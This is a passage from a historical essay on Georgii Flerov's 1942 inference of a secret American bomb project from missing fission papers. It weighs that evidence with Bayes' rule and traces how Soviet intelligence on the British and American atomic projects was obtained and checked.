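According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kurchatov did not reply, and Flerov then decided to write to Stalin. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia biography, reports that Kurchatov thought the work was spectacular. Both accounts may be true, since Kurchatov could have admired the work without replying, or formed his opinion later, after he returned to nuclear physics.

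Kaftanov was the science representative of the State Defence Committee, the wartime body under Stalin that later issued the orders on uranium. He could be expected to understand the letter because, during the two years of Soviet–German friendship, he had visited Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission. Boris Dyakov, the historian of the Physico-Technical Institute, mentions the visit in *ФТИ и первые шаги к атомной бомбе* ("The Physico-Technical Institute and the First Steps to the Atomic Bomb", 2013).

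In the text quoted by the historian German Goncharov, Flerov told Kaftanov that while armies were making history on the battlefields, science was arming itself in the laboratories. He wrote that the first state with a nuclear bomb "will be able to dictate its terms to the world", and that the country could make up for "half a year of idleness" only by resuming the work on a broader scale. If he was counting from the German invasion, he wrote this around New Year 1942. *Атомная эра* dates his appeals to Kaftanov to the spring and summer, so he may have written more than once, or reused an earlier draft.

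In his famous April letter to Stalin, Flerov proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that if others got a bomb first, the consequences would be so great that nobody would have time to argue over who was to blame for abandoning the work at home. He didn't need to show that a bomb was likely, because he was asking Stalin to weigh the cost of some research against the harm that could follow from being wrong.

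Flerov wrote his letters without carbon paper. According to the Dubna lecture, the originals of both letters to Stalin are lost, while Dyakov says only that it is still unclear what happened to the originals of Flerov's letters to the government. A draft of the April letter survives, as does the text that Flerov reconstructed 46 years later, so quotations can differ depending on which text the writer used. In 2000 Goncharov published a study of the distorted versions of Flerov's letters that had appeared in print.

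The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter, and The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter alone would have led him to order a bomb. Accounts in which he reads it and gives the order therefore go beyond the evidence. Flerov also wrote to Stalin's secretary, perhaps because he feared that the letter would not get through.

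The evidence is better for Kaftanov, who confirmed receiving a letter. In a memoir published in 1985, he named it as one of his reasons for approaching Ioffe about a centre for work on atomic weapons. The story gave him a part in starting the Soviet project, so he had a motive to tell it, but he also gave some of the credit to reports from military intelligence.

### The bomb that Flerov sketched

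Flerov described his bomb design in an unpublished article on using the energy inside the atom, which he sent to Kurchatov. He proposed driving two hemispheres of uranium-235 together very fast. Each would be too small to sustain a chain reaction alone, but together they would exceed the critical mass.

Joining the two hemispheres makes such a difference because neutrons escape through the surface, and joining them removes a third of it. Two separate hemispheres of radius *r* have a total surface area of 6π*r*², while the sphere they form has 4π*r*². Neutrons that would have escaped through the flat faces now enter the other hemisphere.

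The difficulty is that the chain reaction can start too early, which Maslov and Shpinel had tried to prevent with their exploding walls. The heat from an early start drives the pieces apart while most of the uranium is still unsplit. If one piece approaches the other at the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, it takes 0.3 milliseconds to cover the last ten centimetres. That is about three hundred times as long as the explosion itself, which takes a millionth of a second. A stray neutron during the approach can spoil the bomb by starting the reaction early.

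Flerov calculated how fast the halves would have to come together. The required speed depends on the spontaneous fission he had discovered, which constantly releases stray neutrons. The more often the material splits this way, the faster the halves have to move.

He had the main points right. He chose uranium-235, relied on fast neutrons and saw that speed of assembly was the central problem of the design. Flerov liked to say that in 1941 a cadet of the Mozhaisky academy had drawn the design of the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison is fair as far as the principle goes, because the Hiroshima bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. But the academy took that name only in 1955, so the remark dates from then or later, and the article he sent to Kurchatov dates from 1942. According to Dyakov, the sketch went into one of Kurchatov's first reports to the government as head of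 Laboratory No. 2, the Moscow laboratory founded in 1943 to work on the bomb.

The design's weakness was that it needed kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235, which nobody in the Soviet Union could yet produce. Flerov could not have read about plutonium, the alternative material, because the American papers on it were still unpublished.

His design would not have suited plutonium anyway. Plutonium made in reactors fissions spontaneously so often that a gun cannot join the pieces in time, so the bomb has to compress the metal with explosives instead. Kurchatov learned this later from material that spies passed on from Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Soviet designers dropped the uranium gun bomb in mid-1948 and tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949.

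### How senior physicists answered

Flerov's seniors had thought about a bomb too. On 12 October 1941 Kapitsa spoke of atomic bombs of enormous destructive power at an anti-fascist rally in Moscow. He said the matter was still doubtful but very probably offered great possibilities. JF Ptak Science Books dates this warning to July 1941 and says the *Physical Review* stopped printing papers on the subject straight afterwards, but the journal had begun withholding them a year before. Kapitsa heard Flerov speak in Kazan ten weeks after the rally. According to *Атомная эра*, Kapitsa and most other leading specialists believed that any practical use of nuclear energy was far off, especially in wartime.

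Ioffe was, understandably, reserved as well. His institute had just left Leningrad on one of the last trains out, and its physicists were working on radar and on protecting ships, which the armed forces needed at once. Flerov was asking for a large share of the country's scientists for a weapon no one knew how to make.

Khlopin had noticed the same gap in the journals. In May 1942 the GRU, the army's intelligence directorate, asked the Academy whether there was any real prospect of using nuclear energy. Khlopin replied that the institutes had suspended their research, partly because they had left their main equipment behind in Leningrad and partly because they thought a military use during the war very unlikely. He added that the lack of publications was the only reason to think that others took the work seriously and were doing it in secret, and he asked the GRU to send the Academy any information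 it obtained.

Khlopin inferred secret work from the missing papers within weeks of Flerov's letter to Stalin but still saw no reason to hurry. He and Flerov disagreed about how soon anyone could build a bomb, and they could not settle that question from the journals.

On 5 June 1942 a government commission recalled Flerov and several other physicists from the army, though it deferred his service only until the end of the year. Ioffe, who had been cautious in Kazan, pressed for his full release, and Flerov joined the institute's staff on 20 August. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History incorrectly dates his return to 1943.

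A biographical essay by Flerov's student Yuri Oganessian quotes a telegram in which the Defence Commissariat told the head of the Air Force Academy to release "Private Flerov" to the Academy of Sciences. By June 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in a front-line squadron, so the telegram may relate to his trip to Kazan the previous winter. He rejoined the institute more than a month before the State Defence Committee issued its first order to resume uranium research.

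## How much the silence proved

Flerov was right that American physicists were working on uranium in secret, but that doesn't show his evidence was strong. In early 1942, an American journal in a Soviet provincial library might have contained nothing about fission for several ordinary reasons, and the strength of his inference depended on his grounds for ruling them out.

### Ordinary explanations

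Lost post, the simplest explanation, cannot account for why the issues that did arrive had nothing on fission, since losing an issue means losing every paper in it. Thinner journals don't explain the silence either. By 1942 the *Physical Review* was coming out half as often as before, but if every subject had shrunk equally, there would have been about half as many fission papers, not almost none.

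Even if general wartime censorship explains the silence, it partly supports what Flerov believed, because censors who hold back fission papers must think that fission might have a military use. Smyth confirms in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that Breit proposed the American vetting scheme mainly because of uranium, although it was meant to cover all the country's scientific journals. Still, a cautious censor may hold back papers on a subject that nobody is pursuing very hard.

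The hardest explanation for Flerov to dismiss was that nuclear physicists had left for radar or other urgent work. If war work took more of them than of other physicists, papers in their field would disappear first and the gap would look selective. Something similar had just happened in the Soviet Union. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov's team demagnetised more than fifty ships between late August and late October 1941 to protect them from mines. The Soviet Union had no bomb project that winter, but an American who noticed the absence of the Leningrad group's fission papers and reasoned as Flerov did would have concluded that it had one.

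The timing of the gap in American papers supports Flerov. The papers became scarce in the summer of 1940, when the United States was at peace, its journals were still full and most of its physicists were still doing their usual work. Radar work explains little of a gap in the volumes for late 1940, but it could explain much of a gap in the issues for early 1942, when most American physicists were working on military problems. Flerov did not name the issues he read, so it is hard to say now how strong his evidence was.

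Some papers on fission still appeared even during the early gap. The bibliography posted by JF Ptak Science Books lists one by Niels Bohr in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and two more in 1941, one on how far fission fragments travel and one on fission caused by deuterons. These would hardly have helped anyone build a reactor. American work on neutrons, moderators and the elements beyond uranium had stopped appearing. Someone who only looked for the word "fission" in the tables of contents would have found it now and then, and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

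### Putting odds on it

Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should change someone's mind. In its odds form it is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Here H is the hypothesis that the United States has a secret bomb project, and E is the observation that fission papers have disappeared. The first term on the right is the prior odds of H, before anyone looks at the journals. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable E is if H is true than if H is false. Multiplying them gives the odds of H given E.

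Suppose, for illustration, that a Soviet physicist starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the Americans have a bomb project, or odds of 1 to 9. He thinks the silence would be 90 per cent likely if there were a project and 10 per cent likely if there were not, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance of a project.

The rival explanations affect the result by changing how likely silence would be without a project. The table keeps the probability of silence with a project at 90 per cent and varies the other figures. All the figures are illustrative.

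| Chance of a project beforehand | Chance of silence without a project | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a project afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 10% | 9 | 79% |

The first row might suit someone with a full set of the *Physical Review* for late 1940. The third is closer to someone with only a few thin issues from 1942. The last may suit Khlopin, who had heard before the German invasion that the Americans and Germans were working hard on uranium. None of these physicists wrote down such numbers, but the table shows how two competent people could look at the same journals and reach quite different degrees of belief.

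Even at 25 per cent, or 14, a government might reasonably pay for a small laboratory to find out whether a bomb was possible.

### Counting one gap three times

Accounts of Flerov's discovery mention missing papers, missing authors and the lack of a reply to his own letter on spontaneous fission. If these were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 9, the combined ratio would be 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. That would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 81 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent.

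This is far too confident, because one cause can produce all three gaps. Once editors hold back fission papers, the physicists who wrote them appear less often in the journals, and replies to letters about fission don't appear either. This happens whether the editors are protecting a bomb project or only being careful. Physicists moving to radar work would have much the same effect.

An analyst should ask how probable each further gap is, given the gaps already found. Suppose that once the papers have gone, the authors' absence is 95 per cent likely with a project and 80 per cent likely without one, a ratio of about 1.2. Once papers and authors have both gone, the missing reply might be 95 per cent likely with a project and 90 per cent likely without one, a ratio of about 1.06. Together these ratios raise the odds of a project from even to about 1.25 to 1, which takes its probability from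 50 to 56 per cent.

The physicists' disappearance from the journals adds a little evidence of a secret project, because a physicist who has only withheld a paper on uranium can still publish on something else, while one who works full-time on a secret project probably cannot. The lack of a reply to the Soviet letter adds less, because many short letters to journals get no response even in peacetime.

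### Why this gap was informative

Flerov could learn something from the journals because he knew how much work had been published before, the papers had disappeared from one subject in particular, and he knew that subject well enough to see what was missing.

The silence was noticeable only because it followed many published papers, which Soviet physicists had depended on. Nobody in Moscow could have noticed an absence of papers on how to build a bomb, because there had never been any.

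The second condition held better in 1940 than in 1942. By 1942 more fission papers were missing, but publication in the rest of physics had also fallen, so an observer who waited would have found it harder to tell the gap in fission from the general decline.

On the third point, Scientific Russia claims that another person would not even have paid attention. That is fair if the other person was a librarian or an ordinary intelligence officer. A specialist knew to expect a follow-up to the Berkeley paper on neptunium and, after a year and a half, a good published value for carbon, and Flerov was not the only specialist who noticed the silence.

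### Silence before there was a bomb project

Physicists in the United States began censoring themselves in 1940, before the country had a bomb project, which counts against the worked example's assumption that silence would be unlikely without one. At the time, Columbia had $6,000 from the government for its reactor experiments. Wellerstein (2013), in *Little boxes of doom*, dates the American decision that a bomb was worth pursuing seriously to 1941, and the full programme followed in 1942. If Flerov had read the journals in January 1941, he would have found much the same gap and inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist.

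Historians can still make this mistake. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the start of the Manhattan Project to the summer of 1940, when the fission papers stopped, but the project began about two years later.

To account for this, the example can split "no bomb project" into two cases. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no secret work at all, a 30 per cent chance that worried physicists are withholding papers while doing a little research, and a 10 per cent chance of a full bomb project. Silence is 10 per cent likely in the first case and 90 per cent likely in each of the others. Multiplying each chance by the likelihood of silence gives 6, 27 and 9 per cent, which add up to 42 per cent. Dividing each result by that total lowers the chance of no secret work to 14 per cent and raises the chance of small-scale work to 64 per cent and of a full project to 21 per cent.

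The silence in the journals raises the probability of some kind of secret work from 40 to 86 per cent, so it is good evidence that such work exists. But it does not help distinguish small-scale work from a full project. Small-scale work was three times as likely beforehand and still is, because both lead people to withhold papers.

Germany's silence about its nuclear research did conceal a project, but a small one. According to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, German researchers told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942 that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Farm Hall was the English country house where the Allies held ten German scientists after the war and secretly recorded them. On the night of the Hiroshima bombing, Heisenberg mentioned that 180,000 people had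 worked on the American bomb, and the chemist Paul Harteck replied that this was a hundred times more than Germany had. The scientists had reasons to play down their work, and some may have known about the microphones, but they were certainly far from building a bomb.

The journals also gave no direct clue to which method the Americans were pursuing, because censors removed papers on graphite, heavy water and enrichment alike.

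### Germans and Japanese who noticed

In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) asks why German scientists were less observant than Flerov, especially after so many of their colleagues had emigrated. Some German scientists had noticed the silence too. At Farm Hall, Otto Hahn remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940, though his date is about half a year too early for the American journals. He thought there had been one Russian paper, on "spontaneous fission of uranium with deuterons", which is probably a garbled memory of Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery.

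Hahn went further in 1964. The German magazine *Physikalische Blätter* had printed a rumour of an American uranium bomb in August 1944, and it later asked several physicists whether they had seen the item at the time. Hahn replied that he had not, but that when all publication on the subject stopped after the war began, "we" naturally concluded that people abroad were working in secret. He added that none of them believed anyone could finish a bomb during the war.

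This is a recollection from nearly twenty years later, and Hahn was not always a reliable witness about the war. In *Enrico Fermi and Uranium Fission*, he calls his wartime research purely scientific and says he continued to publish it, but most of his institute's work on fission was secret. In the same article, he mentions that the Western journals fell silent and says that he and Strassmann consoled themselves with the thought that a bomb was twenty years away. There is better evidence for the twenty-year estimate, because the microphones at Farm Hall recorded him giving the same figure in August 1945.

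German scientists had other signs of American interest. In 1940 an acquaintance wrote to the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker that he was separating isotopes with General Electric. Weizsäcker did not think much of the man, but took the letter as a sign that the Americans were working on the problem.

None of this made the Germans hurry. According to Wellerstein, they believed their own uranium work was well ahead of anyone else's. In the summer of 1944, one of Göring's aides asked Heisenberg about a rumour that the Americans would drop an atomic bomb on Dresden. By his own later account, Heisenberg replied that this was extremely unlikely, because a bomb would need an enormous industrial effort that he could not imagine the Americans had already made.

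As late as early 1945, the FBI, which was running a captured agent's radio as a decoy, received questions from Germany about where the Americans produced heavy water, which laboratories used large quantities of uranium and what protected the workers from neutrons. Whoever wrote the questions knew or suspected that American nuclear work existed. But they did not ask about enrichment, and they assumed the Americans were using heavy water, when the large American reactors used graphite.

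In Japan, a navy committee under Captain Yoji Ito met several times between July 1942 and March 1943 to decide whether a bomb was feasible. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee concluded that the United States was probably working on one, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish during the war. It estimated that Japan would need ten years, and then disbanded.

Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that the disappearance of American publications worried all the committee's members. The passage has no named author and relies on an earlier popular history, so this detail is less certain than the committee's verdict. According to the same passage, the members estimated that a bomb would take half of Japan's copper production and a tenth of its electric power, so they concluded that nobody could build one quickly. Soon afterwards, rumours of German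 and American bomb work reached the Japanese army, and the prime minister called for faster nuclear research.

Khlopin, Hahn and apparently the Japanese committee all concluded, as Flerov did, that secret work existed. They were wrong about how soon it would succeed, and they had little evidence about that except how hard the problem looked in their own countries. The Japanese judged American industry by the standard of their own.

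### What intelligence officers could use

The Allies made the opposite mistake about Germany. In August 1943, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, still told Roosevelt that the Germans might be level with the Americans or ahead of them. Wellerstein writes that by early 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought a German bomb unlikely, and that by late 1944 the Alsos mission, which followed the armies to investigate German science, had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Masakatsu Yamazaki, in a chapter on Japan's wartime nuclear research, writes that British and American leaders had learned by January 1944 how small the German effort was, but didn't tell their own scientists because they feared the news would damage morale.

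German secrecy was only one reason for the alarm. German scientists had discovered fission, and Heisenberg was still in Germany. Silence from a country with such physicists reassured no one, because a bomb project would also have kept its work out of the journals.

Rudolf Peierls suggested a better way to judge the scale of German work, which was to watch the movements of certain physicists. In the American Institute of Physics' *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, he recalls proposing this after British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out what the Germans were doing. He put Heisenberg first on the list. The officers found this peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving Britain.

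Peierls did some intelligence work himself. Each semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at every German university. He thought nobody could fake the lists, because people at the university would notice if a listed lecturer was missing. The lists showed nearly all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects.

There were exceptions, such as Heisenberg, who was not lecturing. A Leipzig student's paper included thanks to another physicist for help with a subject that would have interested Heisenberg, so Heisenberg was either away or too busy to help. Peierls also looked at who was writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal, and compiled from these an incomplete list of people who were probably involved. His main impression was that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash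 program".

Peierls was right, and he had gauged the pace of the work, which nobody could do from missing fission papers alone. A large project has to take physicists away from their teaching, so if most of them are still lecturing, there is probably no such project. Absent lecturers are weaker evidence that there is one. He noted that a British or American list would have looked very different, because atomic energy and other war work had both emptied the departments.

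Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led Alsos, was less hopeful about this kind of evidence. He wrote in late 1945 that the Germans had known as little about Allied science as the Allies knew about German science. Wellerstein reads him as concluding that scientific intelligence had been too difficult in that war, but points out that the Soviets were an exception.

A government can also supply a false explanation for a gap. In 1944 Groves had to decide what captured German agents should report home about American atomic research. His security aides wanted to say that nothing was going on and all the suitable people were busy with other work, which Groves remembered as radar. He overruled them. The message instead described a small academic effort at certain universities and named people who had nothing to do with the project. Wellerstein suspects that such a list might have made a German physicist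 more suspicious, because it left out obvious names such as Fermi's.

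## What Soviet spies reported, 1941–1945

The Soviet government had earlier and better evidence of a bomb project than missing papers. In September 1941, according to Carnegie Quarterly, an agent in London told the NKVD, the Soviet secret police and intelligence service, that Britain had decided to build a bomb. This was seven months before Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

### The MAUD report

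In October the NKVD's London office sent Moscow the report that had led to the British decision. The MAUD committee, a group of six physicists, had spent a year examining Frisch and Peierls's claim that a bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium, and concluded in July 1941 that they were right. Holloway recalls in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the committee estimated a bomb would need 25 pounds and take something like two or three years to build, and that it proposed a method of enrichment. According to The New York Review of Books, Moscow also received a government panel's comments on the report.

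Twenty-five pounds is about 11 kilograms, close to the 10 that Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated, so the figure would not have surprised them. Khlopin had also expected the amount to be in kilograms, but could not imagine anyone enriching that much uranium. The British physicists thought a factory could do it, knew which process they would use and gave a date. Flerov could not have learned any of this from the American journals in Voronezh. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit the secret reports with overturning the Soviet assumption that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

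### Cairncross or Maclean

The two candidates for the London source are John Cairncross and Donald Maclean, both members of the Cambridge spy ring. Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister responsible for atomic research, and Maclean was a diplomat.

The case for Cairncross rests largely on a memorandum by Pavel Fitin, the head of the NKVD's foreign intelligence. *Did the fifth man hand the A-bomb secret to Russia?* (Burrell, 1998) quotes Fitin as writing that the first material came from Cairncross at the end of 1941. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Book Says USSR Got First A-Bomb Secrets from Britain, Not U.S* describes this material as a background report on the government's Uranium Committee, which Hankey chaired. In an interview with the Nuclear Museum, the historian John Earl Haynes said he thinks Cairncross's job gave him access to all the reports that came to Hankey's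 office.

The case for Maclean also comes from Soviet intelligence. The KGB, the NKVD's successor, prepared a set of documents for a Russian history journal and identified the source in a footnote as Maclean, code-named "Leaf". The American writers Jerrold and Leona Schecter cited this footnote in a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, and Cairncross supplied a written denial. He said he had been listed as joint secretary of the scientific committee through a clerical error. He wrote that he had done things like finding transatlantic flights for American scientists, and that the leak came from Maclean, who had access to the committee's papers in 1942.

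Access in 1942 does not explain reports that reached Moscow in autumn 1941. The two code names may also be the same. Burrell gives Cairncross's code name as "Liszt", and Russians spell the composer's name the same way as *list*, their word for a leaf. Someone who found it in a file could have taken it for either man. The KGB may have preferred to name Maclean anyway, since he had died in 1983 and Cairncross was still alive.

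The evidence against Cairncross also has a weakness. Rupert Allason, who published Fitin's memorandum under the pen name Nigel West, relied on his co-author, a former KGB officer, for the Russian documents. The historian Donald Cameron Watt thought the released material showed more about what the KGB wanted people to believe than about what had happened. Cairncross is still the likelier source for 1941, and Maclean may have added to the material later. Either way, an official who handled papers, rather than a physicist, gave away the British physicists' conclusions.

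### A year in the files

Nobody in Moscow acted on the MAUD report when it arrived. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that might be ready in three years could not help stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the NKVD, also suspected a trap. The Cambridge spies were sending so much good material that he wondered whether the British were feeding it to him. A KGB officer later wrote to a colleague, Anatoly Yatskov, that Beria had thought from the beginning the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on work with no future.

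This was more reasonable than it looks now, because leading Soviet physicists had advised that a bomb was far off. If they were right, a British report predicting one within three years had to be a mistake or a fraud. The physicists could have corrected their advice if they had read the report, but Beria did not show it to them.

According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, further material from Cairncross, and later from a source inside the British project, reduced Beria's doubts. His staff had drafted a memorandum to Stalin by March 1942, though he seems not to have sent it then. That autumn, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Fitin prepared a detailed analysis of the intelligence on foreign uranium research. Beria used it for a memorandum that did go to Stalin, covering the military use of atomic energy abroad and whether the Soviet Union could organise similar work.

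Meanwhile, officials were asking scientists for advice without telling them what the spies had found. In May 1942, Khlopin asked army intelligence for anything it had. By then, the NKVD had held the MAUD report for seven months. In it, British physicists had already answered the question Khlopin was trying to answer from journals.

### What Kurchatov learned

The government called Kurchatov to Moscow on 21 October 1942, and he returned to Kazan on 2 December, according to a short account from the Russian grid operator SO UPS. He read the intelligence for the first time during those weeks. The State Defence Committee had already ordered uranium research to resume.

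On 27 November Kurchatov sent his assessment to Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, who was overseeing the work. Holloway summarizes his conclusions: the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and very good physicists had written the British report. Kurchatov called for a wide expansion of the Soviet effort and proposed a special committee under Molotov that would include Ioffe, Kapitsa and the chemist Nikolai Semyonov.

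Kurchatov went into more detail in two handwritten letters of March 1943 to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov quote from both in a text that Libmonster reposted. In the first, dated 7 March, Kurchatov wrote that it was very important to learn that Otto Frisch, a physicist in Britain, had confirmed spontaneous fission. Flerov had looked in two libraries for such a response to the discovery he had made with Petrzhak. News of Frisch's confirmation reached the Soviet Union through spies, nearly three years after the two men had announced the discovery.

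Kurchatov was surprised that the British preferred diffusion to centrifuges as a way of enriching uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium in the form of a gas, so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. In diffusion, pumps push the gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more often. The gas is uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules have a relative mass of 349 with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238. Each barrier can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most

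√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

A plant would therefore need more than 1,600 stages in a row to enrich natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235, even if every stage worked perfectly. Anyone who learned that the British had chosen diffusion could infer that they were considering a very large factory. Kurchatov asked that July for a diffusion machine of his own with 20 stages. At best, it would have raised the share of uranium-235 from about 0.72 to 0.78 per cent.

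The most valuable information Kurchatov found in the intelligence papers was a hint, in what he called "fragmentary remarks", that material produced in a reactor might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. In his letter of 22 March, he told Pervukhin that these remarks had sent him back to the latest American articles in the *Physical Review* on elements beyond uranium. Khariton dates these articles to the summer of 1940 and says they included McMillan and Abelson's, which had prompted the American censorship. Kurchatov reasoned from existing theory that the element now called plutonium should fission when struck by a neutron and release more neutrons. A reactor could make this element, so a bomb-maker would not need to separate isotopes.

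The Americans had not kept this paper secret, so Soviet physicists could have read it at any time since 1940. They had no reason to connect it with a bomb until a few remarks in stolen documents gave them one.

Laboratory No. 2 began work that spring with a plan that reflected both the intelligence and the gaps in it:

| Problem | Soviet view in 1940–1941 | What the intelligence added | Laboratory No. 2's plan in 1943 |
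|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Kharkov physicists proposed centrifuges | The British preferred diffusion | Diffusion or electromagnetic separation |
| Material for a bomb | Uranium-235 | A reactor might make a substitute | Chemistry of elements beyond uranium |
| Type of reactor | Heavy water, or perhaps carbon, with natural uranium | British ideas for heavy water, but not the American choice | Graphite, heavy water and ordinary water in parallel |

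Soviet physicists had mostly thought of a reactor as a source of power, but the prospect of plutonium meant that it might also make material for a bomb. Kurchatov led the work on a graphite reactor himself, with Panasyuk. He did not know whether a graphite reactor would run, so he also assigned Flerov to try natural uranium with ordinary water. That combination cannot sustain a chain reaction, because the water absorbs too many neutrons.

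### Inside the American project

Fermi's graphite reactor started running in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Three months later, as the writer Thomas Powers pointed out in his reply to the Schecters, the Soviet scientists closest to the intelligence still thought Fermi was in New York and did not know what kind of reactor the Americans hoped to build.

Powers used this to rebut the Schecters' book. The book, based on conversations with the retired Soviet intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov, named Fermi, Szilard, Bohr and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, as sources for Moscow. Fermi and Szilard were both present when the reactor started, and either could have passed on the news in a sentence. Like Flerov, Powers argued from something missing, but his case was stronger because a spy who had watched the first chain reaction would almost certainly have reported it, while a physicist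 may fail to publish for many reasons.

The NKVD called its operation against the bomb project ENORMOZ, from the English word "enormous". In August 1943, Soviet officers in New York sent Moscow a cable that American codebreakers could only partly read (NSA 1974). It mentioned information on "Enormous" from an agent code-named Kvant, which the officers had reported on 22 June. This fits Powers's conclusion that Kurchatov received the first American reports in about July. According to an analysis by the physicist Philip Morrison, that batch was apparently only a list of titles with some abstracts, mostly from the Chicago laboratory where Fermi had built his reactor. Even titles could help Kurchatov see which problems the Americans thought worth studying.

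A year later Kurchatov had far more material to read. On 29 September 1944 he wrote to Beria that he had spent the past month on a preliminary study of 3,000 new pages. They convinced him that the foreign effort had brought together scientists and engineers on a scale "unprecedented in the history of world science". By contrast, he called the Soviet position completely unsatisfactory, above all in uranium supplies and isotope separation. Laboratory No. 2 had about 100 people that year, including support staff.

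The letter shows how well an outsider with spies could judge the size of the project. Khlopin and the Japanese navy's committee had to guess it from conditions in their own countries. But the 3,000 pages still left a large gap. Powers cites a December 1944 report in which Kurchatov evidently did not know that Los Alamos existed, although Oppenheimer had been running it since early 1943.

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall supplied much of that missing information. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined its bomb work and crossed to the United States with other British scientists. He passed on information about diffusion, and from 1944 he worked at Los Alamos. Hall, an American physicist there, was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence. Working independently, both men described the plutonium bomb and the need to compress its core with explosives. Compression was necessary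 because plutonium has a high rate of spontaneous fission, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no samples. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the bomb.

By then the spies could report the project's schedule to within about a week. Several agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July 1945, with an expected force of 5 kilotons of TNT, and Beria received a summary of their reports. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as the agents had reported.

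It is less clear whether Moscow knew in advance that the United States planned to use the bomb on Japan. A Carnegie Quarterly review of Holloway's book claims that Fuchs also reported this plan, which depended on the test succeeding. But Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Soviet leaders knew of it, and he thinks Hiroshima surprised Stalin. His statement deserves more weight because Russian archives had released a great deal of material since the review.

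The list of Soviet sources is probably still incomplete, even though Russia has published hundreds of archival documents on the subject since the 1990s (Zhang 2023). Yatskov, who had worked with the agents in New York, said in 1992 that the FBI had uncovered perhaps less than half of his network, and Russian intelligence has claimed ten major agents whom it never named.

### Checking for disinformation

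Beria remained suspicious after the decision to restart research, and Stalin was cautious too. Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* finds that Stalin deliberately kept his distance from the intelligence services' findings when deciding about the bomb. Someone therefore had to check whether the material was sound, and only physicists could do that.

Kurchatov first compared the intelligence with what he already knew. In his letter of 7 March 1943, he noted that Joliot's group in Paris, Fermi and Szilard's in New York and his own laboratory had all found the same number of neutrons per fission. The British method of bringing two pieces of uranium together was also familiar to him from Flerov's design. He said so when he could not confirm a claim, and he told Pervukhin that some conclusions, even on important points, seemed doubtful or poorly supported.

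Such agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone who wanted to mislead Soviet physicists would have surrounded the lie with facts they could check, and the French figures had been in print since 1939. Claims that were new to the Soviet side made a better test, but checking them took time and equipment. Laboratory No. 2 started its cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, on 25 September 1944 and used it to make traces of plutonium. Kurchatov's brother Boris could then begin to study an element he had known only from theory and reports.

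Fuchs and Hall described the same unusual design without knowing of each other's spying. Either both were telling the truth or someone had deceived both in the same way, so their agreement was much more informative than the three overlapping gaps in the journals.

The quantity of material was also evidence that the American effort was large. Laboratory experiments could confirm that plutonium fissions, but not that thousands of people were working on it. Inventing 3,000 pages of consistent research would take a large team of physicists, and a country with enough physicists to do that probably had enough to work on a bomb.

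Soviet physicists repeated the work described in the most important documents. Khariton and his colleagues checked everything in Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb because they could not be sure it was reliable. Repeating the work also protected the spies. Kurchatov shared some of the intelligence with Khariton but could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let others investigate them. Many colleagues came to believe that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

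In November 1945 Beria's officials sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with 22 questions for Niels Bohr, who had visited Los Alamos. In *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, Kurchatov (1945) reported that Bohr's answer about American methods of obtaining uranium-235 had completely satisfied Isaak Kikoin, who was in charge of isotope separation. The meeting was a poor test of whether questioning an outsider could work, because Bohr had told Danish and British intelligence about the approach in advance and, according to Powers, kept to what the American government had already published in the Smyth report.

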